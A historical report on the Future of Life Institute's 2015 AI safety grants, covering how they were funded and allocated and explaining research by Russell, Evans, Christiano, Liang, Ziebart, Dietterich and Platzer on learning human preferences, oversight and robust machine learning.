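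One solution was to spread short projects over more years. For example, a one-year budget of $90,000 could become $30,000 a year for three years, which would free $60,000 in the first year and use money that would otherwise go unspent in the second and third. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for global catastrophic risks, helped redesign budgets this way, and Open Philanthropy thought that about ten projects would have been worse off without his help.

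Because of the funding arrangements, FLI also issued most multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. This made it harder for winners to plan their hiring and get their universities to approve it.

The other solution was to add money, and in about May Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million. At the panel's final meeting in late June, Open Philanthropy's staff concentrated on the proposals that their decision would affect. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest.

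About eight of the 37 winners were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Eight average project grants would cost $1.19 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave. But FLI might have funded some of the eight without that money by trimming other awards.

Open Philanthropy was in an awkward position because FLI was both asking it for money and advising it on the quality of the proposals. Before choosing the finalists, FLI used a poll of reviewers to give Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They still thought the proposals were strong overall and approved of the panel's final choices.

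GiveWell disclosed that one of its analysts, Luke Muehlhauser, had previously run MIRI, an applicant, and that another, Nick Beckstead, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who was helping FLI run the competition. These disclosures covered only Open Philanthropy's side. On FLI's side, Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under Nick Bostrom, who won the largest grant.

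### Where the money went

The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. It was the most FLI had offered in the call for proposals, and more than the five biggest project grants combined. The smallest grant, $20,000, went to Kaj Sotala to study whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do.

FLI grouped its awards only as projects, a centre, and conferences and education. To compare them with the split it had expected, someone has to sort the projects by subject. The table does this by the main thing each investigator promised to produce, whatever their department or the title of their project:

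- Methods, proofs or theories for building and running AI systems count as computer science.
- Forecasts and advice on strategy count as policy, because FLI put forecasting there in its call.
- Legal, ethical or economic analysis counts under law, ethics and economics.
- Events and training count as education.

The table groups the computer science projects under the four headings of the priorities document. A project counts as verification only if its main product is a proof or certificate, so work on systems that face unfamiliar conditions falls under validity. Control includes ways to monitor, understand or correct a running system.

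| Heading | Lead investigators | Grants | Sum | Share | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Aiken, Ermon, Ramana Kumar, Platzer | 4 | $587,563 | 8.8% | |
| Validity | Conitzer, Dietterich, Evans, Fallenstein, Herd, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Parkes, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Weld, Ziebart | 14 | $2,624,138 | 39.1% | |
| Security | Rubinstein | 1 | $98,532 | 1.5% | |
| Control | Christiano, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weller | 4 | $496,650 | 7.4% | |
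| **All computer science** | | 23 | $3,806,883 | 56.8% | 50% |
| **Policy** | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman | 5 | $1,793,930 | 26.8% | 20% |
| **Law, ethics and economics** | Asaro, Roff, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge | 5 | $655,210 | 9.8% | 15% |
| **Education** | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach | 4 | $448,807 | 6.7% | 15% |

### The hard cases

The doubts that matter most concern three machine ethics projects, led by Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld, with grants totalling $675,000. All three teams planned to build moral rules or judgments into AI systems, so the table lists them under validity, as the priorities document does. But FLI's call listed machine ethics under law and ethics. Moving the three projects there would cut computer science to 46.7 per cent, below FLI's expectation instead of above it, and raise law, ethics and economics to 19.8 per cent,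 above FLI's expectation instead of below it.

Two other projects border on economics. David Parkes proposed to coordinate large numbers of AI systems using mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested parties to a good outcome. His project counts as validity because the systems might each do exactly what their owners specified and still together produce a result nobody wanted. Michael Wellman planned to simulate trading algorithms to find weaknesses in financial markets. His methods come from computer science, but the table treats his project as economics because its intended products were market rules, monitoring technologies and regulation.

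Other cases affect only the division within computer science:

- Paul Christiano's project, on machines that act as a human overseer would have wanted, counts as control. Open Philanthropy grouped it with research on learning human values, which would make it validity.
- Benja Fallenstein's grant for MIRI covered corrigibility, which belongs under control, but most of the topics in the proposal fall under validity.
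- Bas Steunebrink studied machines that modify themselves, a verification topic in the priorities document. He rejected proofs in favour of shaping and testing the machines as they learned, so his project is under control.
- Thomas Dietterich, Fuxin Li, Percy Liang and Brian Ziebart worked on systems that meet unfamiliar conditions. Some of them hoped for formal guarantees, and one could therefore call their projects verification.

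Heather Roff's project on "meaningful human control" of weapons belongs under law and ethics, where FLI had listed autonomous weapons, rather than under control research. She was writing for diplomats and lawyers.

### Compared with the expected split

Computer science received between 44 and 60 per cent of the money, depending on how one classifies the doubtful cases, so FLI's forecast of about half was reasonable. Policy certainly received more than forecast, because Bostrom's centre alone received 22 per cent. Excluding that centre, policy received less than 6 per cent of the remaining money. FLI had reserved its largest awards for policy centres, which explains nearly all of the policy money.

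The four education grants cost less than half of what FLI had expected to spend. They paid for a workshop for 45 promising AI students, a summer programme for gifted secondary school pupils, a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, and a series of expert workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The rejected proposals are confidential, so the shortfall could reflect weak applications, few applications or small funding requests.

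Within computer science, validity took more than two-thirds of the money. This is partly because it is such a broad heading:

| Subject within validity | Grants | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 4 | $711,049 |
| Learning what people want | 4 | $689,689 |
| Machine ethics | 3 | $675,000 |
| Other | 3 | $548,400 |

Each of the first three subjects received more than verification did in total. Security got one grant, for Benjamin Rubinstein's software to test how easily an attacker could fool a learning system or corrupt its training data. No grant was specifically for building the containers for dangerous AI that the priorities document had described.

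### The shortage of deep learning

Only two of the 37 winners, Li and Sotala, mentioned deep learning in the project summaries that the Future of Life Institute published. Li, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, received $121,642 to study when image-recognition networks make mistakes. Together the two received 2.1 per cent of the grant money.

Open Philanthropy called deep learning "somewhat under-represented" and suggested that this was partly because of small budgets and the withdrawals they may have caused. That is plausible, but FLI sent its budget advice only to finalists, and other features of the competition could have deterred deep learning researchers from applying. The priorities document did not mention their methods, and FLI would not pay for expensive computing facilities. FLI also preferred work that companies and government agencies would not fund, which counted against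 people whom companies were eager to hire.

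## Learning what people want: the 2015 grants to Russell, Evans and Christiano

Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so several of the 2015 winners proposed having machines learn it from people. Stuart Russell of Berkeley received $342,727, Owain Evans of Oxford $227,212, and Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, $50,000. Together these grants made up about 9 per cent of the round. Russell and Evans worked on validity, while Christiano's work was closer to control. All three had to deal with the fact that what people do is unreliable evidence of what they want.

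### What they promised

Russell promised a mathematical framework for value alignment, experiments with ways of achieving it, and an analysis of how much people stand to lose from a capable machine with the wrong objective. In his abstract, which appears in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, he described the core of the method as a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". He also planned to allow for the limits of human ability, so that a machine would not conclude, for example, that people don't care about curing cancer because they haven't done it.

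With a grant of $227,212, Evans planned to develop algorithms that could learn preferences from people who plan badly and give in to impulses. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, he would test them on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgments of their preferences. He would also study whether a machine could learn all of human values this way.

Christiano proposed a system whose behaviour would depend on what a human operator would have decided if asked. His summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), describes this as a compromise between asking a person about every decision, which is expensive, and letting a machine pursue a possibly mistaken goal on its own.

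### What Russell already had

Russell had been writing since 1998 about inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from how they act. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. In 2004, Ng and Pieter Abbeel, later a co-author of the main paper from Russell's grant, used the idea to teach machines tasks from demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) added cooperation between the person and the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explained why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was not enough. A robot that watches someone get coffee every morning may learn to value coffee for itself, when it should value the person having coffee. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's reward as the person's reward. A harder problem is that the older method assumes the person is doing the task as well as possible, as if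 nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and let the learner try.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore defined a game for two players, a human and a robot. It has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
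- a set Θ of possible preferences, each described by a parameter θ;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the human's preferences;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and preferences, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for later rewards.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. They always receive the same reward, but the robot can base its choices only on the states and actions so far, not on θ or the rewards.

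Because the players share a score, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designers don't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the reward is.

### Solving it

Games in which partners hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, and the computing time can grow doubly exponentially. This one is easier because the human has only one piece of private information, and it never changes.

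We can see how this helps by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ, and the coordinator uses that action to update the odds on each θ. This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one decision-maker acts without seeing the whole state. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The best robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its current belief about θ, not the whole history of the game.

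The problem is hard because the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. If the human has three actions and θ has 10 possible values, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. With 20 values there are about 3.5 billion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues avoided this exponential growth while still finding the best solution in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Because the human knows everything relevant, their solver can work out the human's action for each θ without comparing whole rules. This let them solve larger games, though POMDPs are still hard to solve.

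Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, which a faster algorithm does not solve. The coordinator's solution assumes that both players follow an agreed plan, but nobody can program the human to follow it.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why a perfect demonstration can teach a robot poorly. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

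Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02 together, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot learns only that θ is below a half. Its best policy is then to act on its average estimate of θ, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. But someone with such a slight preference would have preferred 50 of each.

| Human's strategy | Human makes | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Total value |
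|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 staples | θ is below 0.5 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| Informative | 1 of each | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |

The person gains 4.1 from the robot's work by giving up 0.02 at the start. The robot's conclusion is slightly wrong, because θ is not exactly 0.5, but its action is right.

Making one of each is the better opening when the mixed plan is worth more than the best single-product plan. The mixed plan yields 51 items of each kind and is always worth 51, while 92 staples are worth 92(1 − θ), so the two are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. The person should make one of each when θ is between these limits, whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

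The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always best, but the gain from a better strategy is small. That strategy differs from the expert's in about 11 per cent of cases and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3.

### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a simulated robot on a grid. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward alone. The reward at each square depended on where the square was relative to three or ten known points, which the human might like or dislike to different degrees. The robot used a standard learning method that assumes people tend to choose better routes but sometimes make mistakes.

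The expert demonstrator simply took the most rewarding route. The instructive demonstrator chose the route τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures the features of the squares on the route, and φ_θ gives the features the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The first term is the reward for the route, the second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading impression, and η sets the balance between them.

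Across 500 random sets of preferences, the instructive routes did better on all three of the researchers' measures, including how much reward the robot later missed. One map had two rewarding areas. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other, while the instructive demonstrator visited both.

This is good evidence that a teacher who knows how the robot learns can teach it better. But no people took part, and the simulated teacher had an exact description of the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to start giving instructive demonstrations too. That is plausible, but their experiment could not show it.

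### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans studied people who fail to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected to treating human mistakes as random noise, because many follow a pattern. Someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit makes the same mistake each time, and a machine could predict this behavior perfectly while still being wrong about what the person values.

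They concentrated on false beliefs and on *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. In their model, a reward d steps away keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 today, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

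Evans and colleagues imagined Alice walking to lunch on a grid. She takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to her, the café is worth 24 and the discount rate, k, is 1. At the start, the doughnuts are six steps away and feel worth 1.4, while the café is nine steps away and feels worth 2.4, so she sets out for the café. Next to the shop, the doughnuts are one step away and feel worth 5, while the café is four steps away and feels worth 4.8. Economists would call Alice "naive" because she didn't foresee that her preference would change.

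Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated". She knows that she would give in, so she takes an 11-step detour. At the start, the detour makes the café feel worth 2, which is still better than the 1.4 she would get by giving in.

The algorithm runs this reasoning backwards. It starts with many possible agents, each with its own tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and foresight. It calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed route, multiplies this by the agent's prior probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If an observer knew that Alice was naive, that k was 1 and that doughnuts were worth 10 to her, they could infer from her route that the café was worth between about 14 and 25. She would have headed for doughnuts from the start if the café were worth less, and resisted them if it were worth more.

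A false belief could also explain the same behaviour. If Beth's detour passes a noodle shop that is closed, she might have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The algorithm keeps both this explanation and temptation until further evidence distinguishes between them.

### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain such journeys. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and many suggested a false belief, for example that the diner "did not know there was a closer location". The algorithm and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route.

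The comparison of actual preferences was less convincing. After seeing someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, the algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, and 27 of 50 participants (54 per cent) agreed. A model without temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues took the result as support for their method, but their stated margin of error, 7 percentage points either way, already includes an even split. The usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin of about 14 points. The explanations are better evidence that people reason about temptation when they judge what someone wants.

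These tests also fell short of the proposal. Participants judged an imaginary diner's preferences rather than their own, and the team left more realistic settings for later. The team did deliver a workshop paper on procrastination and short-sighted planning, which showed that methods assuming perfect rationality could make arbitrarily bad errors. It also wrote a free online textbook, *agentmodels.org*, partly to attract programmers with no background in AI. By 2016 Evans was working on how to predict a person's considered judgment from signals that were easier to collect, which was close to what Christiano had proposed.

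### What the operator would have decided

A system that trades assets illustrates Christiano's idea. A simple rule such as "buy anything whose price should rise tomorrow" may fail when someone freezes the asset, or when buying it would be illegal or unethical. A person would notice many of these problems but could not check every trade. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the person is involved in each decision only with a small probability. The rest of the time, the system predicts what the person would have decided and does that.

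If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and an operator reviews a random one in a thousand, the operator can spend 45 minutes on each review in a normal working day. Reviewing every decision in the same time would leave less than three seconds for each. The reviews also keep the training data up to date, because they come from decisions the system currently faces. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argued that the idea looked stranger than it was, and that much of his analysis applied to ordinary supervised learning, in which engineers train a system on examples that people have labelled.

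But random review is weak against rare disasters. If one dangerous kind of trade comes up once a day, the operator in this example will see it about once in three years. Christiano's partial remedy, as Davey (2016) reported in *Supervising AI Growth*, was to have people review the decisions from which the system would learn most. For instance, a phone that had never interrupted a call with a calendar alert could ask whether it should have. This works only if the system can detect unfamiliar cases.

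Christiano was also concerned about machines whose decisions people could not judge even if they had hours to do it. He suggested that people use a weaker AI system to help evaluate a stronger one, then use the stronger one to help evaluate its successor. He worried that small errors would build up until the machines resembled a large organisation pursuing goals that none of its members wanted.

The Future of Life Institute's selection of publications from the round includes several from Russell's and Evans's projects but none by Christiano. His later research was far more influential. In 2017 he and colleagues trained AI systems by showing people pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and asking which was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the system learns a reward function that predicts these choices and then trains on that reward. The method shares the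 2015 proposal's central idea, that a person judges a small sample and the machine acts on predictions of that person's judgment. Christiano's *Publications* lists papers from 2019 and 2020 that applied human feedback to language models, and AI companies later used the approach to train chatbots.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these methods need a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. If that model is wrong, more data can make the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

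In a further simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing. One that assumed perfect behaviour also did badly, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect route and the teacher had no way to distinguish between them. The robot did best when it assumed a fairly competent person who made some mistakes. Malik and colleagues later relaxed the game's assumption that people are rational.

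Allowing for mistakes in this way does not solve the problem Evans had raised, because a persistent bias can look exactly like a preference. His own method does better, but only for biases a programmer has thought to include. In Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, he gave the example of someone who promises to clean the house and then goes to a party instead. This person may have given in to temptation, or may value living for the moment. Both explanations fit the behaviour, so observing more of it would not show which is right. Evans thought that separating biases from values was difficult or even impossible in general, and counted this realisation among the project's results. He and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford also wrote about wrong models in inverse reinforcement learning. By 2018 Evans had turned to Christiano's idea of using AI to help people think through decisions,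 for which FLI gave him a second grant.

This negative result is probably as valuable as the algorithm. It answers much of the question in Evans's proposal about learning the whole of human values, since observation alone is not enough. People also have to give the machine assumptions about which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes.

### The Berkeley group

Russell's project led to a research group as well as papers. In spring 2016 he taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" with Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. About 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates took part, and they then began meeting weekly. That August Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*), about 16 times his FLI grant. Open Philanthropy listed Dragan, Abbeel and Griffiths among the centre's investigators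 and collaborators, along with Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, who had won their own FLI grants.

The group kept developing the game, and one version was about whether a robot would let someone switch it off. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced *inverse reward design*, which treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definitive statement of it. For example, before a cleaning robot empties the flowerpots in a greenhouse, it should consider that its designer may have been thinking only of kitchens. In experiments, the method reduced the harm from badly written rewards.

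Researchers now usually call such problems *assistance games*. For years they could solve only small ones, but in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, presented AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the likely rewards, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

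Better planning does not solve the problem of modelling people. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), including Russell, considered someone who is still learning how to get what they want. Such a person's early mistakes are weak evidence of their preferences, like the failure to cure cancer in Russell's 2015 proposal. The researchers proved that some methods can reliably infer a learner's preferences if the learner improves in certain ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

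## Dependable machine learning: the 2015 grants on proof, attack and unfamiliar conditions

A machine with a suitable aim can still fail because the world has changed since its training, its software contains a bug, or an attacker has tampered with its data. Several 2015 grant winners worked on such failures, and their projects were the closest in the round to mainstream computer science. Most of the teams had done related work before. Many of their methods suited the small, well-defined models of the time better than today's large neural networks.

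### Measuring errors without correct answers

Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 for "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). He was mainly concerned with distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. In his summary for the Future of Life Institute, he complained that most systems "happily continue to predict and act" on inputs completely outside their scope.

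Engineers normally measure a system's error rate by comparing its answers with correct ones, but in a new setting those may not be available yet. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate the error rate without them. The method works if the input divides into three parts, or "views", that give independent evidence about the answer.

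A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose a car has three pedestrian detectors that use a camera, radar and a heat sensor. They are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, whether or not a pedestrian is there, and their mistakes are independent. In a new city nobody knows these figures, but the car can count how often each pair agrees:

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
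| Camera and radar | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| Camera and heat | 63% | 3% | 66% |
| Radar and heat | 56% | 6% | 62% |

Let c be twice a detector's accuracy, minus 1, so that c is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect detector. Doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two detectors' values of c. The three products here are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the camera's c. Without any labelling of pedestrians, this shows that the camera's c is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 per cent.

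Detectors that were right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree as often as detectors that were right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, so the method must also assume that the system is better than chance. Two detectors would give only one product of two unknowns, so the method could not work out either one.

Statisticians used a version of this trick in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers, and Liang had been publishing on related mathematics since 2013. Steinhardt and Liang extended it from yes-or-no verdicts to systems that give a probability for each possible answer. The data needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible answers, so ten answers need about 125 times as much as two.

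They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make each test image, they chose three pictures of the same digit at random and took every third pixel from each, which guaranteed three independent views. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, altered the brightness of another 10,000 by increasing amounts, and estimated the model's error on these without using the labels. The estimates were accurate even for severe changes. They also retrained the model on the unlabelled images. This made it less accurate when the change was slight, but after large changes the new model performed about as well as one trained on labelled images altered in the same way.

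Steinhardt and Liang built the images to satisfy the method's assumption, so the experiment shows that the mathematics works when that assumption holds. In real data, the views often fail together. If fog caused the same errors in all three detectors, so that they always agreed, the method would estimate their accuracy at 100 per cent. Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their work and left open what happens when views are partly dependent. The assumption is also hard to apply to the language models of 2026, since a written question rarely splits into three independent parts.

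### Answering only when every model agrees

Liang's group also looked for a system that would give either a correct answer or none. Their example was a person asking how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is much better than a wrong number. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) proposed a system that considers every model that fits its training data and answers only if they all give the same answer.

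They applied this rule to translating questions into database queries. Suppose a system has seen the correct translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", but nobody has told it which word produces which part of the query. The state names must produce the states. The instruction to look up cities could come from "cities" or from "in", and the instruction to look up an area could come from "area" or from "of". That leaves four possible models:

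| Source of "city" | Source of "area" | Translation of "area of Ohio" | Translation of "Ohio area" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | area | area, Ohio | area, Ohio |
| cities | of | area, Ohio | Ohio |
| in | area | area, Ohio | area, Ohio |
| in | of | area, Ohio | Ohio |

All four models agree on "area of Ohio", so the system answers, even though it has never seen the phrase. They disagree on "Ohio area", so it abstains. If the true model is among the four, a unanimous answer must be correct. This holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, since the adversary can only make the system abstain more often.

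Larger problems have far too many models to list, so Khani and colleagues allowed fractional models, in which a word can produce, say, half an instruction. The set of models is then infinite but smooth, and comparing two of them is enough to check whether they all give the same answer to a question. If the models give different answers, those that match the first model's answer form an infinitely thin slice of the set, and a randomly chosen second model has zero probability of falling in it. So if the two models give the same answer, the whole set almost certainly does.

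The team trained the system on 600 questions from GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, and tested it on the other 280. It produced complete queries for 59 per cent of the test questions, about 165, and all of those queries were correct. The best existing system scored 91.1 per cent, or about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A user who can pass unanswered questions to a person might well prefer the team's system.

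The method did not guarantee the perfect score, because real questions break its assumptions. "Largest", for example, has different meanings for rivers and cities, so the team had to treat pairs of words as units. The true error rate could also still be almost 2 per cent, even after 165 correct answers in a row.

Computer scientists had studied sets of models consistent with the same data since the 1970s, though mostly for yes-or-no classification. The rule does not work well for modern neural networks, which can fit the same training data in so many ways that some would disagree about almost any new input. Engineers can still compare a few models and treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, since all the models may make the same mistake.

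Liang continued to do safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a grant of $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017 for him and three graduate students. That was about five times what FLI had given. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run FLI's competition, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

### Preparing for the worst case

Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago wanted systems to become less confident as conditions became less familiar. He noted that existing methods tended to do the opposite.

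He studied *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. The usual remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose a cleaning robot learns to recognise dirt from 990 pictures of tiles and 10 of carpet, then moves to a house where 90 per cent of the floor is carpet. Reweighting gives each carpet picture a weight of 90 and each tile picture a weight of about 0.1. The ten carpet pictures then carry 90 per cent of the total weight, so one wrong label among them could badly mislead the robot.

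Ziebart's method instead treats prediction as a game. The predictor assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and an imaginary opponent chooses the true answers to make those predictions look as bad as possible. The opponent must stay consistent with certain averages in the training data. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, gave the solution for the standard measure of error as

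P(y|x) ∝ exp( [P_train(x) / P_test(x)] × θ·φ(x, y) )

Here φ describes the input x together with a possible answer y, θ is the set of learned weights, and the fraction is how common the input was in training divided by how common it is in use. If the evidence favours "dirty" over "clean" by a score of 3 and the two frequencies are equal, the robot gives a probability of 95 per cent that the floor is dirty. If that kind of floor was a tenth as common in training as it is in use, the score shrinks to 0.3 and the probability falls to 57 per cent.

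When inputs have many features, almost every input looks unfamiliar, and the predictions can become too cautious, close to coin tosses. Liu and Ziebart let users specify which features should carry over to new conditions. In a small artificial example, predictions improved as they applied the training evidence more widely, then got worse when they applied it everywhere.

The grant extended a basic method the two had published in 2014. One result was *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016), which applied the approach to predicting quantities instead of categories. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) later used it in control engineering, with safe landing as the motivating example. Flight data cover only a limited range of conditions, and the method estimates how wrong the model of the aircraft's aerodynamics might be outside them. The approach needs good estimates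 of how common each input is, which are much harder to get for photographs or text than for a few flight measurements. That has probably limited its use in the largest models.

### Unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted systems to behave carefully when they encountered things their designers had never considered. Etopia News gave the title of his project as "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation".

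Dietterich started from *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 95 per cent. The usual guarantee fails if new data differs from the old. He planned to add a score for how unusual each input was, so that the system would detect kinds of object it had never seen. Systems that plan actions would rule out unsafe outcomes before choosing the most useful action. They would also monitor more of the world than their task required, to detect side effects.

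False alarms make this difficult. Suppose one input in 10,000 is truly new, and a detector catches 99 per cent of new inputs but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. The detector will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. The explanations mentioned in the project's title matter because someone has to decide quickly which alarms to take seriously.

According to Mallah, the grant would "launch" the work on unknown unknowns. The detection methods were probably not new to the team, since Dietterich was lecturing on AI for catching fraud and insider threats four months after the grants began. The team's first-year publications include a paper on how much data a detector needs to learn which patterns are rare.

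Dietterich also disagreed with much of the press coverage of the awards. He told Etopia News that ordinary software bugs, as well as growing capability, could cause a loss of control. People could usually stop a faulty program by rebooting, but he expected that making computers more secure against attackers would also make them harder to stop when they went wrong. If he was right, progress on what FLI called security could set back what it called control.

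Fuxin Li's smaller project applied similar caution to deep learning. Researchers had recently found that changes too small for people to see in an image could greatly increase a network's errors. Li proposed to estimate a network's confidence from how much a new image differed from the kind the network handled well, so that a robot could avoid dangerous moves based on a doubtful identification. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for chatbots, because nearly every request is new in some respect.

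### Proofs about software and physics

A program that controls a vehicle can be free of bugs and still cause a crash, because safety also depends on speed, distance and brakes. André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon writes both the program and the physics in one logical language, *differential dynamic logic*. A typical safety claim has the form

safe start → [(control; motion)*] no collision

The star means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". KeYmaera X, the group's prover, helps people prove the claim and checks the proof.

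Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If its program checks the distance only every tenth of a second, and the robot can speed up by 1 metre per second squared between checks, it could travel another 20.5 centimetres and reach 2.1 metres per second before braking. It would then need 2.205 metres to stop, or 2.41 metres in all. A rule that lets the robot continue whenever it has 2 metres left would pass a simple check of the braking formula and still allow a crash. A proof that covers both the program and the motion would expose the mistake.

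Users also have to trust the prover. Assured Autonomy's *KeYmaera X* puts the code that every proof relies on at about 2,000 lines, short enough for people to examine closely. A bug elsewhere might stop the prover from finding a proof but would not make it accept an invalid one.

Platzer and Jan-David Quesel published the first KeYmaera in 2008. KIT's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* lists the paper introducing its successor, KeYmaera X, under 2015, the year the grants began. The Future of Life Institute credits the project with "major contributions" to KeYmaera X. It also lists a January 2016 paper by Nathan Fulton and Platzer on proof certificates that other software could check independently.

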